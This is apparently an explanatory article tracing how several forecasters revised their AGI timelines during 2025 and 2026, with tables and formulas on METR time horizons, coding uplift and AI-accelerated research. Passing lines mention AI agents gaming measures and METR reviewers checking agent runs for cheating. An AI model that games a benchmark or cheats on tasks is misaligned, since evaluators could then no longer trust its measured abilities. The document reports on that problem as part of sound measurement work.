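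Patel's critic Cindy Wu objected that much of the difficulty in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the better data came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

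That answer is weaker for jobs whose important knowledge is never written down, like his editors' work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointed out that METR's finding covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that automation but doubt that companies can collect the data to train AI for other work, and METR's report has no evidence on that point. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years, but doesn't expect this to make them very different in kind.

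According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil still has a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by 2027. Patel's measure is harder because it also counts how quickly the AI learns the game.

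## The AI 2027 authors: later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have revised their forecasts every few months since 2024, and they usually recorded why. When they published AI 2027 in April 2025, their median dates for AGI were 2028 and 2031, respectively. By January 2026, these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Ten months later, both thought AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027.

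In the table below, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. SAR is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace software engineers. The entries up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's record, and the later ones from its 2026 updates.

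| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | Unchanged since 2022 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 revision, though he doesn't remember exactly |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 | Early model results, and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research engineering |
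| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | Mainly the "benchmarks and gaps" argument |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | Results from both April 2025 models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 | Corrections to the models, and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's assessment |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 |
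| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2030 | None in the group's record |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | January 2035 | The AI Futures Model, adjusted by judgment |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030, from early 2032 | Faster growth in time horizons |
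| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Three methods that gave similar dates |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | The same methods, with extra time for model errors and data shortages |
| November 2026 | Both | SAR | Likely during 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo to around mid-2029 and Lifland to around mid-2033.

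### The two models of April 2025

Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, built two models to accompany AI 2027, both forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines it as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't require the AI to decide which experiments are worth running, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to do that at least as well as a typical researcher at a leading company.

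The first model extrapolated the trend in METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI can complete with a given reliability. The modellers guessed how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder, then calculated when the trend would reach that length. They also had to guess whether each doubling would take as long as the last or less time.

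Their "benchmarks and gaps" model started with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It forecast when AI would reach the top of that benchmark, then added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and the real job. For example, a real engineer works on much larger programs and often waits a long time to find out whether a change helped.

The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because the models might be flawed or incomplete and because other forecasting methods gave later dates. He added a year to get from there to AGI.

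The same research moved the two men in opposite directions. Early results brought Lifland's AGI median forward from 2035 to 2032, while the benchmarks-and-gaps argument pushed Kokotajlo's back from 2027 to 2028. Kokotajlo had expected AGI in about two years, so the gaps were new delays to him, but Lifland was surprised by how short they looked. Their medians were three years apart in April 2025, down from eight in mid-2024.

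According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario in 2027 despite Kokotajlo's late revision because 2027 was still his most likely year, and also "because it would be annoying to change".

### Corrected errors and the later dates of 2025

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both models. Lifland checked it for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes.

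One of titotal's main targets was the version of the time-horizon model in which progress speeds up. Each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* doublings take

*d* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10*d* (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*d*. If the first doubling takes five months, AI can complete tasks of any length, even a million years, after 50 months. Here is how long it takes to reach a given horizon under the model, compared with ordinary exponential growth at five months per doubling, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

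| Starting horizon and target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1 work year | 65 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 work years | 81 months | 41 months |
| 9 seconds to 1 work year | 98 months | 44 months |

With the accelerating curve, making the target ten times longer adds only four months, and starting with AI that is 100 times less capable adds only seven. METR's measurements of what AI could already do therefore had little influence on the date, which came mostly from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The measurements available in 2025 couldn't establish that 10% figure, though some acceleration may be reasonable to expect, since a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one.

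After the corrections, the two versions gave medians of 2029 and 2030. Lifland noted that they still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He cited both the corrections and METR's developer trial, so it isn't possible to say how much of the two-year shift came from titotal's critique.

The group replaced both versions that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models had. The new model tracked effective compute and used the time-horizon trend to estimate how much an Automated Coder would need. In the model, as effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding at AI companies, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Once AI does all the coding, the pace of research depends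 heavily on AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments.

Much of the shift to later dates came from assuming that AI would speed up research less, before it could do all the coding, than in the old models, which included a considerable speedup at that stage. The change was partly an improvement in the modeling and partly a new opinion about something nobody had measured well.

Corrections explain less of Kokotajlo's revisions that year. He said in August that he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's assessment, and in November that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median moved later by about two and a half years. If his yearly chance of AGI had been constant, the passage of nine months would account for nine months of that shift, with the rest coming from evidence and judgment.

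### New data in early 2026

The next revision is the easiest to trace to measurements. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon data and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their central estimate of how long time horizons take to double fell from 5.5 months in January to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

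Some of that change came from METR remeasuring older models, and some from the forecasters reassessing existing results. But the newest models had also stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

Kokotajlo made another change that was closer to pure judgment. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one-year tasks. The shorter target requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which take about six months at his new rate. Lifland moved his date about as much as Kokotajlo did without listing any such change, so the faster trend probably explains most of the shift in both dates.

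The group also cited evidence from outside its model, including Claude Code's revenue, which had reached an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respected still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave those predictions only a little weight, because many other researchers expected it later. But it reasoned that if nobody at the companies had believed coding automation was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

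### The coding-uplift calculation

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether a finite one would be enough, and people still disagreed about how much the doublings would speed up. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls these "huge weaknesses", and titotal had attacked the second. The forecasters kept time horizons as one way of estimating the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder and added two others, based on coding uplift and revenue.

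Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the calculation tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of *U*, and the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

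| Changed estimate | Months remaining | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 8 | May 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Requirement of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

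Each month added to the doubling time delays the date by a little over four months. The requirement, which refers to the distant milestone, affects the date much less. This is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where forecasters' estimates of the requirement differed by many years' work.

The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or about one doubling every two months. But the later survey came just after Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The forecasters recalculated as if it had arrived on trend and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. Deferring to them moved his date by about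 six months.

His estimate of today's uplift was also a compromise. He treated 1.04, from METR's second trial of software developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value, because developers who relied on AI had tended to avoid the trial. At the high end, Anthropic's April survey averaged 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed the figure for coding alone would be higher.

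The group acknowledged that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. That is true if staff inflate the amount above 1 by the same proportion each time. The argument is less reassuring because METR's first group of developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. If people become more enthusiastic with each new model, they will report rapid growth in uplift even if their speed has hardly changed.

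The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Their central estimate of current revenue growth was five- to sevenfold a year, rather than Anthropic's tenfold, because they expected growth to slow soon. A company can also earn more by devoting more of its chips to customers or raising its margins, without getting any closer to an Automated Coder.

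The uplift method has to fit into the rest of the full AI Futures Model, in which the doubling time shortens over time because the model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI has automated follows an S-shaped curve that would level off only above 100%. The model accounts separately for AI's effect on the pace of research. Kokotajlo moved the combined result of the three methods one month earlier, to November 2027, because progress seemed to be running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, up from the 65% that *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated in February.

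Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because he chose the inputs for all three. All three also depend on the same projection of how fast AI will improve, so if that projection is wrong, they will all be wrong.

Kokotajlo's date moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. Part of these shifts may come from a change in definition, because the August dates explicitly assume no slowdown and the earlier ones did not. The group described its timelines as only slightly shorter.

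### Back to 2027 in November

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published an update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. All of the forecasters now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Their chances of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder had been January 2030, so his forecast became at least two years earlier in less than three months. Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been the end of 2028, so his became at least a year earlier.

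They said the biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they had inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
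| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method filters simulations from the AI Futures Model, which generates many possible futures by drawing each uncertain input at random. The forecasters kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. These runs were so rare that the new median depends on what used to be the model's most extreme results. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date moved later, because runs that fit both figures accelerate less sharply.

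Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right and some of its inputs were wrong. It is less reliable if the model's structure is wrong, because the runs may fit for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations are useful because most of them don't rely on the full model. They still mostly point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

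METR was also uncertain about its own figure, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's historical rate. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, so at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. A forecast that treats 1.7 as the observed value therefore understates the uncertainty in the measurement it relies on.

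The November evidence called into question the main reason for the later forecast of December 2025. The AI Futures Model had moved full coding automation years later, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. The group's new estimate put the actual speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If that estimate holds up, the forecasters improved their model in 2025 but made one of its most important assumptions less accurate.

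Other evidence from the same month pointed in the opposite direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In real work at those companies, the tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario implied. Both findings can be true, because AI that finishes many short tasks can speed up a human team a great deal. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has no human team to divide up its work, so the ability to do long tasks matters much more for that milestone than for the current speed-up.

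Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but a bit too far. He thought the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies proceeded at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Are the models just intuition with numbers?

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 and credited the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. He added that he was probably convinced by it because recent events had already shaped his intuitions, such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. This gave critics some of their best evidence, because on his account his intuition changed first and he then used the argument to express it.

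Titotal worried that readers would mistake a set of guesses for rigorous research because it came with code and probability distributions. The complaint is similar to Yudkowsky's about Cotra's spreadsheet but more specific. In the time-horizon model, one assumed number about acceleration largely determined the result, and few readers would have noticed.

One defender replied that the models had served to check that the authors' worldview didn't contradict reasonable assumptions, not to produce it. This fits how *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario, as based on war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI as well as trends. The AI Futures Project itself replied that its forecast was still, "unfortunately", the best in the world, and that critics should try to produce a better one.

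If the first reply is right and the model is a check on the authors' opinion, readers can't count the model as a second piece of evidence for that opinion. The second reply may well be true, but the best available forecast can still be poor.

Lifland's record is a better defence against the charge that the models merely reflected his opinion, because their results surprised him in both directions. In December 2024, his early results gave earlier dates than he expected, and he moved his median from 2035 to 2032. A year later, the new model gave later dates, and he moved it back to 2035. In August 2026, the forecasters also tried to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates. They admitted that they might still have favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift estimates.

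The forecaster's judgment still has a large effect after the model has run. With Lifland's inputs in January 2026, the model put about six years between the median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He then moved the first date later and the second earlier, which cut the gap to about three years. He brought TED-AI forward because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy.

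His adjustments have a mixed record so far. In April 2025 he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, while the model's estimate was December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth, so he again chose a later date than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Three months later he was forecasting the harder Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that collaborators who shared a model published such different forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other. In the August forecasts, they disagreed mostly about how long automation would take if it didn't come soon. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, and Lifland saw the same chance by June 2027. But Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030,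 while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

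## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Kokotajlo and Lifland used METR's time horizons as one input to a larger model. Forecasters can also extrapolate the trend directly. They take the length of tasks AI can do now and how quickly it has been doubling, then calculate when AI will be able to do tasks long enough for it to take over AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, both revised forecasts partly because of this evidence.

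### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

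According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers next fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. If *p* is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is exactly 50%. Take an AI with a horizon of five hours and, for simplicity, *k* = 1. It has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person an hour and a quarter, and a 20% chance on one that takes 20 hours.

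The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks at the horizon, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that more attempts help only with tasks the AI sometimes gets right.

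He also thinks that someone who already knows the software might, in some cases, finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's contractors take, because the contractors are new to it. A five-hour horizon would then correspond to half an hour of an experienced employee's work.

### How much the doubling time matters

METR found in a 2025 paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of just under five hours. A horizon that starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* days reaches *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. The figures below start from a five-hour horizon in late November 2025 and count a work month as 167 hours.

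| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Reaches one work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Seven-month trend since 2019 | 19 hours | November 2028 |
| 170 days | Greenblatt's forecast in August 2025 | 26 hours | April 2028 |
| 135 days | Pace of early to mid-2025 | 39 hours | October 2027 |
| 122 days | Four-month trend since 2024 | 49 hours | August 2027 |

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months instead of every seven, AI reaches month-long tasks 15 months sooner. An error in the starting point shifts that date less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or just under five months if horizons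 double every four months.

The same re-analysis changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. It couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the error would grow as AI moved on to them.

Past doubling times may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an enlarged version of METR's task set, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share so quickly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026.

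### Greenblatt's two revisions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave AI a 25% chance of being able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45%. The length of tasks AI could do hadn't reached the eight hours he had thought possible by then. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, yet he hadn't seen a very large jump. The faster growth of 2025 could also have been a one-time increase from OpenAI's o3, with the older pace resuming afterwards.

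The fact that full automation had not yet arrived accounts for very little of this revision. If the yearly chance had been constant, nearly eight months without it would have lowered the 25% estimate only to about 22%.

He first estimated when AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. If the length of tasks AI could do doubled every 170 days, this would be about four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance. He then allowed roughly two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months for the rest of AI research. Adding these to the four years puts the automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

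His even-odds date was slightly later than this sum because, as he explained the following year, each stage has a small chance of taking very long. Those chances accumulate, so the median of the total is longer than the sum of the medians.

By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In a footnote, he gave a more exact figure of about 26% for full automation, meaning that dismissing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave 30% to a weaker milestone, AI R&D parity, at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. The parity milestone comes from Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026).

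His probability for full automation had therefore returned to almost exactly its January 2025 level. But 15 months had passed, so the same probability now covered a considerably shorter period.

Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. He would have treated this as ordinary variation if Opus 4.6 hadn't exceeded his expectations again a few months later. He had also seen AI do very large jobs. Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run, almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt had his own system of AI agents work on two software projects that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work, although he had to remind them of their priorities and nudge them to continue. He also expected progress to speed up during 2026, because companies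 were about to train models with much more computing power.

He says he underestimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked about 20 times as long, and he found a factor well above 100 plausible. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so a factor of 4 gives a little over one work week and a factor of 20 gives about six work weeks.

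Greenblatt had underestimated how much it helps when work is easy to check. An agent can keep repairing its program until it passes the tests, and companies can train the model with the same kind of check. An agent that finds and repairs nearly all its mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of task it can finish, which means each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. He thought this had already begun for easily checked tasks, somewhat earlier than he had expected.

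Being wrong by a factor of five raised his estimate only from 15% to 26%, because much AI research is expensive to check or depends on judgment about which experiments to run. He thought AI's judgment was improving much more slowly than its other abilities. When he gave his agents a difficult AI research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their effort on small adjustments.

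His median for AI R&D parity was early 2031, and his median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later. He warned that these numbers weren't very stable, and that another week of thought had just moved them moderately later. They predate METR's November report on Anthropic, which changed many other forecasts.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, though she doubted METR could measure anything that long. Her 2022 revision had relied mostly on argument, but measurements could prove this forecast wrong within weeks.

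To grow from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours by the end of 2026, horizons had to double about every 174 days, close to Greenblatt's forecast of 170. To reach 40 hours, they had to double every 132 days, roughly the pace Greenblatt had measured for 2025, so Cotra was giving only about a one-in-five chance that horizons would keep growing as fast as they had that year.

In February METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra abandoned her earlier forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She now guessed that the longest horizon of any model would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

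The 12-hour figure alone was weak support for this. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, half an hour above Opus 4.5's estimate, to 66 hours. Cotra said she didn't take the number literally and put more weight on the individual results. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She reasoned that if AI could do that in February, it was unlikely to be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

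Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by the end of the year takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. Her new forecast therefore depended on the uncertain 12-hour estimate being about right and the recent pace holding, but not on growth accelerating.

The latest figures fall between Cotra's two forecasts. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is the usual 50% horizon, it is around 40 hours, which is the top of the range she gave in January and well short of 100. The median she abandoned was proportionally closer to 40 hours than the one that replaced it. Extending the four-month trend from Opus 4.5 would have given 39 hours on the day METR published the result. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task set, and the year has a few weeks left. So far, though, the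 simplest extrapolation has been more accurate than either of Cotra's adjustments to it.

In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI would nearly automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her this was too high. After Opus 4.6 was released, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the estimate seemed about right again, because she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out such automation. She still thought it was much more likely to happen in the next three to five years, and her median for the parity milestone that spring was early 2030.

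Cotra had changed her view again by 6 November. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that a naive reading of METR's report on Anthropic implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. She said that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument depends on how quickly Anthropic's models are improving overall, and hardly at all on time horizons.

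### Why the measure is wearing out

METR can find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50% only if it has enough tasks that the AI fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Long tasks are expensive to create and time, and METR had often estimated their lengths without reliable data on how long they take people. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It judged the model roughly on trend, but had to rely partly on information from Anthropic.

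In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows both as a tenfold gain. Some of the rapid growth as models passed through that range may have come from the time-horizon scale itself.

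Adding longer tasks won't fully solve the problem, because long projects tend to divide into short ones. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, since each step depends on what the last one revealed, but they can split a month-long software project, with one person building the checkout page while another builds the stock-control page. Under METR's rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and Cotra suspects that many months-long projects are closer to this than they look.

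If she is right, AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The time horizon would then mean little just when forecasters most wanted to use it. Cotra doubts that dividing the work would succeed completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, that is nearly the same as the time one person would need, but for longer projects the two could differ widely.

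In November 2026 METR replaced its task set with one that includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check, but that the models did worse than people on tasks that call for judgment. It also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

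AI's time horizon also seems to be much shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark, but estimates of the gap differ widely. In April, Greenblatt thought the horizon on a random task at such a company was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't growing quickly. In November, Naam calculated that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap was widening. Naam used 80% reliability and inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't exactly comparable.

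Multiplying Naam's factor of 33 by the factor of 20 that Greenblatt found for easily checked software gives a variation of about 660-fold in AI's time horizon across kinds of work. METR expects the horizon to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. At four months per doubling, a 660-fold increase takes about three years, so a forecaster who extrapolates a single time horizon can move the forecast date by that much just by choosing which tasks to count.

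## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Time horizons describe what AI can do now, but several forecasters who revised their timelines in November 2026 were responding to evidence about how fast one AI company was improving its models and how much of that pace came from AI itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which reports a pilot study, had already mentioned economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Most of the evidence that this acceleration had begun came from AI companies' staff surveys and counts of code.

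### What a speed-up does to a date

Suppose AGI is six years away at the pace of the past few years. If a model reaches a benchmark score a year early, a forecaster might conclude that five years' worth of progress remains and move the date one year earlier. If AI makes research go 1.7 times as fast, the six years' worth of progress takes 3.5 years, and the date moves two and a half years earlier. For someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away, the benchmark result would still move the date by only one year, but the speed-up would move it by more than eight.

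The effect is much larger if the pace keeps rising. Write *D* for the years' worth of progress that remain at the old pace, and *s* for today's pace as a multiple of the old one. If the pace doubles every year from now on, then

years remaining = log₂(1 + 0.693*D* / *s*)

| Pace of research | Wait if 6 years' worth remains | Wait if 20 years' worth remains |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 years | 20 years |
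| Steady at 1.3 times the old pace | 4.6 years | 15.4 years |
| Steady at 1.7 times | 3.5 years | 11.8 years |
| 1.7 times now, doubling every year | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |

In the last row, requiring an extra 14 years' worth of progress adds less than a year and a half to the time until AGI. If a forecaster expects the speed-up to compound, the amount of progress they think is still needed has little effect on the date they predict.

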